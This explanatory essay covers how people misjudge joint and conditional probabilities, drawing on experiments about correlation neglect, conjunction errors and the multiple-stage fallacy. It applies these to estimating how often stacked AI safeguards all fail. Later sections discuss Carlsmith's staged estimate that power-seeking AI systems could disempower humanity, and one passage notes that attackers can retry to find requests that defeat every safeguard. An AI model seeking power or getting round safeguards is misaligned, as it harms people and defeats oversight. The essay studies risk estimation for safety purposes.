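E and F are independent, and a cautious investor would split the money equally between them. G is identical to E, and H is already an equal split between E and F, so the same investor should put everything in H. An investor who overlooks that G and H tend to rise and fall together will think that adding some G spreads the risk, and will put a third of the money in G.

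On average, students put 44% in G. In the twin problem, the same students chose mixtures of E and F equivalent to putting only 13% in G. Across the four pairs, 61% of students never chose matching portfolios, and only one student did so every time.

An average of 44% is closer to an even split than to the third that correlation neglect predicts. Many people divide their money equally among the available options, and Eyster and Weizsäcker found that this rule explained the students' choices better than pure correlation neglect. When they sorted students into three simple types, they classed about 75% as even splitters and 16% as neglecting correlation. In a more flexible model, 91% ignored correlation and reacted only weakly to differences in risk between assets. Both models suggest that only about one student in ten took proper account of correlation. The models differ on whether the rest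 wrongly assumed independence or never thought about probabilities at all.

A further test avoided this ambiguity by offering students just two fixed portfolios of assets that tended to move in opposite directions, which made the more balanced portfolio safer than it looked. The riskier portfolio would seem better in every respect to anyone who assumed independence, and 29 of 30 students chose it. Eyster and Weizsäcker then showed 39 other students the final payments of each portfolio, which removed the need to think about correlation, and only 20 chose the riskier one. Correlation neglect can therefore also lead people to undervalue a good backup, one that does well when the first option does badly.

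Earlier researchers tested whether people invest differently when the correlation between assets changes. Kroll, Levy and Rapoport (1988) varied it from −0.8 to 0.8 and found that people invested in much the same way. Kallir and Sonsino found the same in *The Neglect of Correlation in Allocation Decisions* (2009), but they also asked participants to predict one asset's return from the other's. The answers showed that participants had noticed the correlation, even though they did not use it when they invested.

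How people learn about a correlation seems to affect whether they account for it. In *How to Alleviate Correlation Neglect*, Weber, Laudenbach and Ungeheuer (2019) asked students and private investors to divide €10,000 between two assets, once with a correlation of 0.6 and once with −0.6. Participants who watched a series of joint returns diversified significantly more when the correlation was negative, but those who read a table of the joint probabilities behind those returns did not. When the range of returns was more complicated, only participants who saw the draws as bar charts clearly adjusted to the correlation.

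This could help explain why some experiments find no neglect. *Correlation neglect and case-based decisions* (2018) tested for a form of correlation neglect in which people reason from similar past cases, and found no sign of it. Participants put a value on a lottery after watching its results alongside those of a second lottery, and they knew whether the two were related.

Some investors may even prefer correlated assets. Cornil, Hardisty and Bart (2019) report in *Easy, Breezy, Risky* that ordinary investors find such assets more familiar and predictable and wrongly conclude that they are less risky. These investors made safer choices when they saw the returns of the whole portfolio.

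### Power plants that bring each other down

In the experiments above, options fail together because the same condition, such as a low exam score, affects them all. Backups can also fail together because one failure puts extra strain on the rest. Elga and Oppenheimer studied this in *The Policy Consequences of Cascade Blindness*, using a game in which each player ran ten power plants and decided how much electricity to produce. Unused electricity cost money, but a plant that could not meet demand crashed and incurred a penalty.

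For half of the players, the plants were independent. For the others, part of a crashed plant's demand moved to the plants still running. This transfer let those plants sell spare electricity and acted as a kind of mutual insurance, but it could also overload them and set off further crashes.

In a version with 119 players and real payments, all ten plants crashed in about 14% of rounds when they were linked, and never when they were independent. Players with linked plants lost an average of $21,715 in game money per round, while the others earned $42,203. Yet players with linked plants had fewer warnings, because between three and six plants crashed in only 14 rounds, compared with 65 when the plants were independent. Elga and Oppenheimer suggest that small failures prompt people to leave a larger safety margin, and that people who see few of them cut the margin until everything crashes.

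To test whether players had knowingly accepted this risk, the researchers ran another version with 307 players. Some saw a live graph of how many plants would probably crash at each level of production, and some saw a graph of their likely profits. The table shows average earnings over ten rounds. A player who made the best choices could expect to earn about $830,000 with either kind of plant.

| Graph | Independent plants | Linked plants |
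|---|---|---|
| None | $628,962 | $205,968 |
| Likely number of crashes | $766,134 | $563,323 |
| Likely profits | $819,886 | $802,155 |

The gap almost closed when players saw the graph of profits, so most had probably misjudged the risk rather than chosen it. Players with real payments also learned from experience. In the first round, an average of 4.3 linked plants crashed, compared with 1.3 independent ones, but by the tenth round both figures were about 0.6. Many players had to go through a total collapse first, which would do real harm outside a game.

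Nobody asked the players how likely a total collapse was, so the game does not show that they treated the plants as independent. They might have known that one crash could cause others and still failed to see how steeply the danger rises as the safety margin shrinks. The game is better evidence that people underestimate joint failure than that correlation neglect is the cause.

### How far a backup school resembles a safeguard

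A second safeguard, like a second school on an application list, matters only when the first has failed, so its value depends on how likely it is to succeed in those cases. A low exam score corresponds to a hard case, and two rejections correspond to joint failure. In both settings, people can be tempted to judge the backup by its overall record, such as an admission rate of 55% or a failure rate of 10%. Rees-Jones and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, an applicant who neglects correlation gains no more from several applications than from one, because all of them go to schools with the same threshold on the same exam. Similarly, several safeguards that all miss the same requests would protect no better than one.

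Participants in the experiments knew the thresholds, the range of scores and that one exam decided everything. This was enough to show them that the outcomes were as dependent as they could be, but they failed to use that dependence. AI developers usually have to estimate how much the failures of their safeguards overlap, which gives them more ways to go wrong, but having to investigate the overlap might also make them think about it more carefully.

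Participants in the school experiments also never stated the chance of two rejections. The χ of 1.0 is inferred from the lists they submitted. A safety researcher who writes down a probability of joint failure is doing a different task. Writing the number down might make the researcher notice the assumption of independence, or it might encourage them to multiply the separate failure probabilities.

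The participants risked a few dollars of their own, while a failed AI safeguard can do serious harm to other people. Evidence from the British and Kenyan applicants suggests that higher stakes do not reliably prevent the error. In *Correlation neglect in asset prices*, Guo and Wachter (2025) also find signs in US stock returns that investors mistake repetitive earnings news for new information. But none of this evidence involves people responsible for the safety of others.

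Someone trying to misuse an AI system has a reason to look for requests that defeat every safeguard, and can try again after each failure. This can make joint failure more common under attack than in ordinary use. No one picks exam scores to make both schools reject a student, so a person who neglects correlation could be further off about AI safeguards than the students were about admissions.

Finally, the participants decided alone, within minutes and without expert advice. AI developers can consult engineers who have seen backups fail together, and can run the same difficult requests through all their safeguards to count how often they all fail on the same request. The results would resemble the joint returns that helped investors in the study by Weber and colleagues, although nobody in that study was judging safeguards.

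## Do people overestimate or underestimate the chance that several events all happen?

Most people answer too high when researchers ask them directly for the probability that several independent events all happen, instead of inferring it from their choices as in the school experiments. This error is called conjunction overestimation. The same person can also neglect correlation, even though conjunction overestimation seems to contradict the evidence that people underestimate how often related options fail together. For example, someone who estimates a 10% chance of joint failure whether the failures are independent or closely related has neglected the correlation, and 10% may be too high in both cases.

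In an early demonstration, Bar-Hillel (1973), *On the subjective probability of compound events*, let people bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, with the marble put back each time. The chance of winning was 48%, but most people preferred this bet to a single draw with a 50% chance.

Some probability judgments are too high no matter how the events depend on each other. Under the conjunction rule, the probability that two events both happen can't exceed the probability of the less likely one. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) described a woman called Linda, a philosophy graduate who cared deeply about social justice. Of 142 students, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. Doctors who ranked the likely symptoms of a patient broke the rule in 91% of cases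 on average. Graduate students who had taken several statistics courses did better with Linda, but 36% still broke the rule.

Linda's description makes the feminist detail seem fitting, so people may have judged how well each statement matched her instead of how probable it was. Researchers have used games of pure chance to test whether people also make mistakes when there is no story to mislead them.

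### Three spinners

In *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, Fischhoff (1985) asked about 210 people, recruited through a student newspaper in Oregon, to estimate the probability that the arrows on three spinners would all stop in the black. Each spinner was a circle with a black sector and an arrow, and people judged twelve sets of three. Some saw the spinners as a lottery with a $100 prize, and one group saw only the three probabilities as numbers.

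Forty-five percent of them obeyed the conjunction rule on at least ten of the twelve sets, and 22% obeyed it on all twelve. Another 27% broke it on at least ten. The table shows the average answers.

| True chance | Everyone | Those who mostly obeyed the rule | Those who mostly broke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 32.2% | 14.9% | 52.8% |
| 1.6% | 13.5% | 3.9% | 30.3% |
| 0.2% | 7.7% | 1.5% | 19.4% |

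The proportional error was larger for rarer events. Even people who mostly obeyed the rule estimated the rarest events at about seven times their true probability. Part of this may be noise, because an estimate of a tiny probability can be too high by a lot but too low by only a little, and a few high estimates raise the average. But the same people judged single spinners fairly accurately, even when the sectors were very small, so they had more trouble combining the probabilities than reading them.

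Fischhoff asked another group to do the task in reverse, colouring sectors of blank spinners black so that all three arrows would land in the black 25% of the time. On average they coloured about 38% of each spinner, which gives a chance of less than 6%. For a target of 0.2%, they coloured about 3% of each, which gives roughly 0.003%. They did not have to state a small probability as a number, so unfamiliarity with small numbers is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

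The stakes made little difference, though they were all imaginary. The prize did not raise people's estimates, and neither did a story in which the spinners stood for a landfill leaking, someone being exposed to the chemicals, and that person falling ill. People gave almost the same answers whether the story put them or a stranger at risk.

### Averaging instead of multiplying

Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, tested the idea that people average the probabilities of events instead of multiplying them. The 29 participants, students in Basel, watched draws from five boxes to learn how common each kind of marble was in each box. They then estimated the chance of drawing particular marbles from two boxes at once.

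These joint estimates were 0.18 too high on average after 40 marbles from each box, and 0.17 too high after 80. For example, someone might answer 0.58 when the true probability was 0.40. Estimates for single boxes were only 0.03 to 0.04 too high. More experience helped people rank the joint events from least to most likely, but it did not lower their estimates.

A formula called the configural weighted average model can produce this pattern:

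judged P(A and B) = β × (the lower probability) + (1 − β) × (the higher probability)

The weight β lies between 0.5 and 1, so the lower probability counts for at least as much as the higher one. Nilsson and colleagues set it to 0.8, which had fitted earlier data well. For events with probabilities of 50% and 80%, the model gives 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 80%, or 56%. If the events are independent, the correct answer is 50% × 80%, or 40%. A weighted average can never be lower than the smaller probability, so people who average keep breaking the conjunction rule. They still rank pairs of events fairly well, because the average tends to be higher when the true probability is higher.

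Among participants who answered consistently, the model predicted answers better than multiplication did for 74% in the first half of the experiment and 62% in the second. The rest mostly seemed to multiply. The difference between the two groups in the second half could be due to chance.

A second experiment, with 41 students, tested whether people average because multiplying from memory is hard. Half of them could see their own estimates for the single boxes while they judged the pairs. Their joint estimates were 0.08 too high on average, compared with 0.20 for those who had to remember the numbers. But by the last round, eight of the 20 people who could see their estimates broke the conjunction rule in fewer than 10% of their answers, while six broke it in more than 90%. Seeing the estimates helped those who knew to multiply do so accurately, but it also made those who averaged do so more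 consistently.

Thinking about the single events first may make people's answers a little more consistent. Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird (2012), in *The Probabilities of Unique Events*, asked 39 people for the probabilities of two events and of both happening. The three answers contradicted each other in 62% of cases when the question about both came first, and in 51% when it came last.

Psychologists still disagree about the exact process. Jenny, Rieskamp and Nilsson (2014), in *Inferring conjunctive probabilities from noisy samples*, found further support for the weighted average, and Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer (2015) trace many errors to a general habit of combining probabilities by adding rather than multiplying. Fisk, Marshall and colleagues (2019), in *An account of subjective probability judgment for joint events*, propose that people start from the less likely event and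 adjust. Another proposal is that people follow the rules of probability but make random errors. Nilsson and colleagues found that the people who broke the conjunction rule most often were also among the most consistent in their answers, which is evidence against random error as the explanation.

### Three safeguards, by intuition and by calculation

The three safeguards each fail in 10% of cases. A person who averages, as in the model, would think that the whole stack also fails in 10% of cases, because any weighted average of three 10% rates is 10%. Multiplying the failure rates gives 0.1%. With the hard cases described earlier, the true figure is about 3.7%.

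| Method | Estimated joint failure | If failures are independent (0.1%) | With the hard cases (3.7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging the failure rates | 10% | 100 times too high | 2.7 times too high |
| Multiplying the separate failure rates | 0.1% | Correct | 37 times too low |
| Multiplying the conditional probabilities | 0.1% or 3.7%, depending on the case | Correct | Correct |

Intuition can therefore overestimate the chance that a stack of safeguards will all fail when calculation underestimates it. Someone who averages the correct failure rates of the separate safeguards can't underestimate joint failure, because the conjunction rule caps it at the lowest of those rates. When the rates are all equal, their average equals this cap, which is the upper Fréchet bound.

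However, averaging works badly for comparing designs. Suppose one safeguard fails in 1% of cases and a developer adds a second that fails in 50%. With β at 0.8, the model gives a joint failure probability of 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50%, or 10.8%. The second safeguard would seem to make the system about ten times more likely to fail, although it can only reduce the chance of joint failure or leave it unchanged. A person who judged this way might reject a cheap safeguard that was worth adding.

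Few people are likely to average the probabilities exactly. When Fischhoff showed people three spinners, each 12.5% black, their average answer for the chance that all three would land on black was about 8%. The averaging model predicts 12.5%, and the correct answer is 0.2%. People who mostly obeyed the conjunction rule said about 2%, and those who mostly broke it said about 17%. If people judged three safeguards with 10% failure rates in the same way, the typical answer would probably be above 3.7%, but people with a better grasp of probability would probably give a lower one. Nobody in these experiments judged safeguards, so this is only a rough guide.

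The school experiments suggest that people do not always average. In the opening example, the two schools reject 50% and 45% of applicants, so the model predicts that people would estimate the chance of two rejections at 46%, close to the true 45%. Yet participants in the later experiment chose schools as if the rejections were independent, which would give 22.5% in that example. Perhaps people choosing a list of schools only compare how easy each one is to get into and never estimate the chance of two rejections. The same person may therefore overestimate the chance of joint failure when asked about it, but choose a backup as if that chance were lower than it is.

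How people receive the numbers also affects their estimates. The memory aid led more students to multiply, which improved their estimates because draws from separate boxes are independent. If failures tend to occur together, the same aid could replace an estimate that is somewhat too high with one that is far too low. An AI developer who has each safeguard's failure rate in a spreadsheet is in a similar position to the students who had the aid, and probably has more training in probability. Multiplying as if the failures were independent therefore seems the more likely mistake for the developer, though this is an inference from experiments with students drawing marbles.

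Nilsson and colleagues tested only independent events, so their results do not show whether people who multiply probabilities would adjust for a correlation. They note that people break the conjunction rule about equally often, in roughly 40% to 60% of cases, whether or not the events are related. That would make sense if people combine the separate probabilities in much the same way either way.

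### The chance that at least one event happens

Either all the safeguards fail or at least one works, so the two probabilities must add up to 100%. People who average the individual probabilities therefore overestimate the chance of joint failure by as much as they underestimate the chance that at least one safeguard works. For three safeguards that each catch 90% of cases, averaging gives a 90% chance that at least one works, but the correct figure is 99.9% if failures are independent and 96.3% with the hard cases.

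Several experiments have found that people underestimate the chance that at least one of several events happens. In *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, Carlson and Yates report that people very often judge "A or B" to be less likely than one of the two events alone. This is impossible, but it is consistent with people averaging the two probabilities. In Bar-Hillel's study, people preferred a single draw with a 50% chance of winning to seven draws from a bag of marbles that was 10% red, although the seven draws had a 52% chance of producing at least one red marble.

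Fischhoff asked people about larger numbers of events. For twelve single spinners, their own estimates for each one implied a 99.6% chance that at least one arrow would land in the black, but on average they said 67%. For the twelve sets of three spinners, the group averages ranged from 35% to 54%, again lower than the 72% to 84% implied by people's estimates for each set. Yet these answers were close to the true figure of 45.5%, because people had also overestimated the chance of each set and the two large errors roughly cancelled out.

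Underestimating the chance that at least one of several events happens makes a system look more dangerous than it is if the events are safeguards working, but safer than it is if they are parts breaking in a machine that needs every part.

The error also depends on how a problem is described. Yousif and Keil (2020), in *Illusory causal connections and their effect on subjective probability*, asked people to imagine drawing from a jar of 20, 100 or 300 marbles, one of them red. They would draw as many times as there were marbles, putting each one back. The chance of drawing the red marble at least once is 63% to 64% in every version, but people's average estimates were between 38% and 42%. Other people imagined a button with a 1 in 20, 100 or 300 chance of giving a prize, which they could press 20, 100 or 300 times respectively. The chance of winning at least once is the same as with the marbles,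 but these estimates were 19 to 31 percentage points higher, and on average about right.

Other measures showed that the button could even make people too optimistic. Given a choice between 100 presses that together had a 63% chance of at least one prize and a single press with a 65% chance, 71 of 100 people took the 100 presses. When asked to divide 100% among the possible numbers of prizes, people put the chance of no prize at only 25%, when it was actually 37%. With the marbles, they put it at 62%, when it was actually 36%.

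Yousif and Keil suggest that people imagine the button's prizes as a limited stock that must eventually come out, whereas returning each marble to the jar reminds them that earlier draws don't affect later ones. They acknowledge that other explanations are possible. Their results count against the common claim that people always underestimate the chance that at least one of several events will happen. The results also make it hard to predict how people would judge the chance that repeated attacks on an AI system eventually succeed, because such attacks could feel like either the jar or the button.

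### When listing the causes makes a risk look smaller

Sometimes the events are different routes to the same harm. Uma Karmarkar and Daniella Kupor found in 2023 that people often think a harm is less likely after learning the probability of each route, and called this the Unlikelihood Effect. UC San Diego's *The More Specifics People Have on Potential Dangers* describes one of their experiments, in which 390 people read that everyone had a 58% chance of getting a flea bite that causes an infection. Those who also saw a list of the fleas responsible thought the risk was higher, but those who saw the list with a small probability beside each flea thought it was lower.

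The correct method is to add the separate probabilities, or to use the total if it is given. A person who averages them instead would conclude that a 58% risk spread over seven kinds of flea is only about 8%. In *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) tested whether such mistakes explain the result. They reanalysed the original data and ran six new experiments, which confirmed the effect. But in most of the original experiments, a small group who gave very low answers produced much of the effect, while most people answered close to the correct total.

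In their first experiment, Ingendahl and colleagues asked people to explain their answers. The effect was strong among those who did not mention the 58% total and absent among those who did. People might have made up these explanations afterwards, so the researchers tried two kinds of help: a pie chart of the separate probabilities, and a practice problem that required adding up similar figures. The table shows how much lower people rated the risk when they saw the separate probabilities, measured in standard deviations.

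| Risk | Routes and total | Help | Effect without help | Effect with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infection from fleas | 7 routes, 58% | Pie chart | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Infection from fleas | 7 routes, 58% | Practice problem | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Harm from too little vitamin B12 | 21 routes, 96% | Pie chart | 1.39 | 0.87 |
| Inflammation from pollen | 2 routes, 86% | Practice problem | 0.85 | 0.37 |

The help always reduced the effect but removed it only once. In the vitamin experiment, people who saw the 21 separate figures never saw the total, and only eight of them could state it exactly. Another 99 came within four points, but 76 of those answered 100, which may have been a guess. Some people may also have misunderstood the question. In another experiment, Ingendahl and colleagues asked separately about infection from a specific flea and from any flea, and the effect appeared only in the answers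 about a specific flea. Misreading and bad arithmetic therefore explain a good part of the Unlikelihood Effect, though perhaps not all of it.

Earlier research found that people usually think an event is more likely when someone spells out the different forms it could take, as with the list of fleas without numbers. Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, showed in six studies that spelling them out can also make the event seem less likely, especially when people would easily have thought of the details themselves. They argue that a longer description makes an event seem less simple, and that people take this as a sign that it is unlikely.

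A safety report might similarly list ten common causes of failure, each of which disables every safeguard in 0.3% of cases. If no two occur in the same case, all the safeguards fail together in at least 3% of cases, but a reader who averages the ten figures would conclude 0.3%. The experiments with fleas and vitamins suggest that some readers would make this mistake, and that stating the total clearly would help many of them. Fischhoff likewise advises giving people the probability of a rare event directly instead of the probabilities of its parts. But a single figure for joint failure is useful only if it accounts for how the safeguards' failures are related, and readers can't check that from the figure alone.

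## What goes wrong when many conditional probabilities are multiplied?

The product of several conditional probabilities is only as accurate as the probabilities themselves. Forecasters often use this method for events without a track record, such as a political upset or an AI catastrophe. They split the event into stages, guess the chance of each stage and multiply. Although people who judge a combination of events directly tend to overestimate its probability, as the experiments with spinners and marbles showed, forecasters who multiply their guesses can end up with a number that is far too low.

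### Six stages for a nomination

In August 2015 the American statistician Nate Silver put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination at 2%. Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) reprinted his explanation that he had given Trump a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages, from keeping the public's attention to winning a majority at the party convention. Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 1.6%.

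By March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's method then implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, but prediction markets put the chance at 74%. Trump won the nomination.

Trump's victory is weak evidence against the forecast, because events with a 2% chance happen about one time in fifty. The gap between the forecast's 25% and the markets' 74% is stronger evidence, because the forecast was calculated partly from the chance of passing the last two stages given success in the first four. The markets could have been wrong too, but the people betting had watched Trump pass those four stages.

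Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, found that the 1.6% estimate of Trump's chance led to a contradiction that was visible from the start. Trump's 16 rivals faced much the same hurdles. If all 17 candidates had a 1.6% chance, their chances would add up to about 27%, although one of them was almost certain to win. They argue that the mistake was treating the stages as independent, because the qualities that help a candidate through one stage also help in the next, and winning builds momentum.

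Suppose, for example, that Trump was equally likely to be a strong candidate, with an 85% chance of passing each stage, or a weak one, with a 15% chance. Before the contest, his chance of passing any single stage is 50%, as in Silver's forecast. But each success makes it more likely that he is strong.

| Stage | Chance of passing, given the earlier successes | Chance of getting this far | Chance of getting this far if stages were independent |
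|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 74% | 37% | 25% |
| 3 | 83% | 31% | 13% |
| 4 | 85% | 26% | 6% |
| 5 | 85% | 22% | 3% |
| 6 | 85% | 19% | 1.6% |

In this example, Trump's chance of the nomination rises from 19% to 72% after four stages, close to the markets' estimate. A low initial forecast could also have been reasonable. If the chance that he was strong had been only 10%, he would have started at 3.8% and still reached about 72% after four stages.

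Silver later called the forecast a big mistake. According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, he thought the main problem may have been his reliance on educated guesses instead of a statistical model. He also warned that a single event is a poor test of a forecast and that people might overcorrect after such a surprise.

### Three faults in the inputs

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses Silver's forecast to illustrate a more general error, in which someone lists many stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get a number that is far too small. He traces the error to three faults.

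Forecasters may fail to condition each stage on the earlier ones. When Silver estimated Trump's chances of collecting delegates in spring 2016, he may have pictured the Trump of August 2015 instead of one who had already won the early states. Knowing to condition on earlier stages may not be enough, because imagining four surprising victories changes people's beliefs less than seeing them happen.

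People are also reluctant to give probabilities near 100%. For the markets' odds to be right, Trump needed something like a 90% chance of collecting enough delegates and then an 80% chance of winning the convention. Yudkowsky points out that those figures would have sounded overconfident to anyone who had read about how often confident people are wrong. A little caution at each stage greatly lowers the product, and anyone who wants an event to look unlikely can list more stages. If the right probability is 95% at every stage and a forecaster says 80%, six stages give 26% instead of 74%, and ten give 11% instead of 60%.

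Finally, forecasters may leave out other routes to the outcome. Say a wedding guest has an 80% chance of catching her bus and, if she does, an 80% chance of catching her train. Multiplying gives a 64% chance that she arrives by bus and train. If she could find a taxi in half of the remaining cases, her chance of arriving at all would be 82%. Yudkowsky did not think this error mattered much in Silver's forecast, but he had often seen it elsewhere.

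Of these errors, only the failure to condition each stage's probability on the earlier stages is a form of correlation neglect. Being reluctant to assign probabilities as high as 95% or leaving out a route to the outcome would distort an estimate even if the stages were independent.

### A defence of breaking things down

The chain rule holds for all events, so multiplying conditional probabilities can't itself be a fallacy. If the estimate is too low, either some of the probabilities were too low or the forecaster mistook the probability of one route to the outcome for the probability of the outcome.

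Yudkowsky's other example was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that someone can revive them later. Kaufman had multiplied probabilities across a long list of things that could go wrong. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that he had conditioned every step on the earlier ones. For example, his figure for the cryonics company going bankrupt assumed that society had not collapsed first. He also said that he had looked for other routes to revival and found none likely enough to matter, and that he had wanted cryonics to work, so he had no motive to add obstacles.

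He conceded part of the criticism, agreeing that it is hard to imagine several surprising events and fully absorb their implications, which is a reason to trust such estimates less. He also later corrected his first version, which had included so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure.

Kaufman still thinks the method is usually a good one, and his best example is the conversion funnel. A company that wants to know how many people will buy something after seeing an advert estimates how many will click on it, how many of those will fill a basket and how many of those will pay. He reports that this works much better than guessing the final figure directly. But companies can often measure these rates. They can count how many people who filled a basket went on to pay, so they don't have to imagine what the earlier steps would imply, as forecasters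 of unprecedented events must.

There is little direct evidence on whether breaking an event into stages improves forecasts. Kaufman noted that Yudkowsky had given only two examples, and asked for more. A reader of Yudkowsky's post quoted a comment from Kaufman's Facebook page by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, who recalled that the top forecasters there used such breakdowns all the time. Those forecasters were accurate, but they might have been just as accurate without the breakdowns. Seeing their separate estimates did help people in the marble experiment by Nilsson and colleagues, but they never had to work out how one event should change the probability of the next, which is the hardest part. A better test would randomly assign forecasters to give either staged or direct estimates of many real events, then compare both with what happened.

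Yudkowsky recommends avoiding the method altogether. People would then have to make a single overall judgment, and such judgments tend to be too high for combinations of events. His point about conditioning still stands after the replies, since even Kaufman accepts it. Whether the other two faults are present depends on the case, so a critic has to show which probability is too low or which route is missing.

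### Shared uncertainty

Stages can be correlated even if none of them affects the next. This happens when a forecaster is unsure about something that bears on all of them.

Take three safeguards whose failures are independent of each other once their failure rate is known. The rate is the same for all three, but nobody knows whether it is 1% or 19%, and both are equally likely. The average is 10%, so it is tempting to multiply 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 and report a joint failure probability of 0.1%. The correct method is to work out joint failure for each possible rate and then take the average:

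0.5 × 0.01³ + 0.5 × 0.19³ = 0.00343, or 0.34%

The true chance is therefore more than three times the simple product, and nearly all of that chance comes from the possibility that the safeguards are bad.

The chain rule gives the same answer. The first safeguard fails with probability 10%. A failure is 19 times as likely at a 19% failure rate as at 1%, so if the first safeguard fails, the chance that the rate is 19% rises from 50% to 95%. The chance that the second safeguard also fails is then 18.1%. After two failures, the chance of a third is 19.0%. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.34%.

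The formula that Littlewood and colleagues explained for pairs of programs also applies to two such safeguards, but the variance now measures how unsure the forecaster is about the failure rate. Joint failure is even more likely if some cases are also harder than others.

Uncertainty has this effect only if it is shared. If a separate coin toss set each safeguard's failure rate at either 1% or 19%, the failure of one would not change the probability that the others fail, and the probability that all three fail would still be 0.1%. A forecaster therefore has to ask why the rates are uncertain. If the same test produced all three figures and that test might be too easy, much of the uncertainty is shared.

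### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known staged estimate of AI catastrophe comes from Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith considers AI systems that can make plans, understand what power would do for them and outperform the best humans at tasks such as science or military strategy. He estimates the probability that such systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. His argument has six premises, and he gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

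The table shows his figures beside two later sets. The first comes from *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who chose his numbers quickly to show where he disagreed. The second consists of median answers, dated May 2023, from superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) whom the company Good Judgment asked to review the argument.

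| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 90% | 58% |
| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 95% | 5% |
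| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 69% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith warned readers about all three faults Yudkowsky identified. He wrote that people may not update enough on earlier premises and may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. He treated his 5% estimate as a lower bound because an AI catastrophe could also happen if some of the premises were false, and said he would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases. He also described the estimate as unstable, since it moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Combining his lowest figures for the premises gave about 1%, and combining his highest gave about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but did not publish new figures for the separate premises.

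### Did the six steps make the estimate too low?

Soares argues that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will tend to arrive at a combined probability of about 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects this habit.

That coincidence is weak evidence, since many estimates would fall between 1.6% and 12.5%. Carlsmith also gave a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. Carlsmith deliberately made the two versions consistent, so their agreement is not independent evidence against Soares.

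Soares's figures are more informative. He got 77% with three premises and 69% with six, and he took the drop as a sign that he hadn't fully escaped the fallacy. But the drop is only eight points, while he and Carlsmith differ by 64 points on the same six premises, so most of their disagreement is about AI. For example, Soares thinks that AI systems able to do a trillion dollars of damage would very probably be able to do far worse.

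In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith partly agreed about that premise. He wrote that he was considering a higher probability for it because worlds with such damage and worlds where humanity loses control may be more closely related than he had allowed. Raising that probability from 40% to 80% would double his overall estimate to about 10%.

Soares and Carlsmith also discussed what could link the premises. Soares argued that if the first few surprising stages come true, some underlying force probably makes the rest likely too. Carlsmith suggested that this could be very fast AI progress, or a civilisation that is generally bad at handling danger. He saw no obvious reason why the date powerful AI arrives should affect how hard it is to make safe. But the probabilities could still be related if they depend on the same uncertain question, such as whether Yudkowsky's general view of AI is right.

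This kind of link can have a large effect. Someone who gives 90% weight to Carlsmith's figures and 10% to Soares's gets 7.3% if she averages the two sets premise by premise and then multiplies. If she first works out the answer on each view and then averages, she gets 0.9 × 5.1% + 0.1 × 69%, or 11.5%. The second answer is right because each premise that comes true is evidence for Soares's more pessimistic view, whose weight should have grown from 10% to 59% by the time the first five have come true.

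In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith proposes making the shared factor a premise. Someone forecasting Trump's nomination could first estimate how likely he is to be an unusually effective campaigner, then estimate his chances of nomination if he is and if he isn't. Carlsmith also defends long chains for events that require many separate things to happen, such as being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery.

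Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, tried to allow for uncertainty by giving each step a range instead of a single figure, and put the risk of catastrophe at about 1.6%. He argues that averages mislead when the possible values differ by factors of a hundred or more, and that the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. Even if he is right, a small chance that the risk is very high can still account for most of the probability of catastrophe, as in the example of safeguards with unknown failure rates. Bates also treated the uncertainties about different steps as independent, which he considered a reasonable approximation, but this makes it rare for every step to get a dangerous value at once. Carlsmith had noticed the same problem when he drew values for his premises at random. The range of answers narrowed, but the method missed some of the correlations.

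The superforecasters' estimates allow a rare comparison between a product and a direct judgment. Their median estimates for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, but their median estimate of the chance that all six were true was 1%. Part of this gap may come from the arithmetic, since the product of several medians need not equal the median of each person's product. The rest could be because they conditioned too little when judging the premises, or overestimated the conjunction when judging it as a whole. Nobody can yet check which figure is closer to the truth. Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat in response, partly because he did not find their written arguments persuasive.

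### Layers that need each other

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity could survive powerful AI. Technical barriers could stop anyone from building it, governments could ban the research, the systems could have harmless goals, or people could detect and disable the dangerous ones. If each has a 50% chance of working given that the earlier ones failed, the chance that all four fail is 6.25%.

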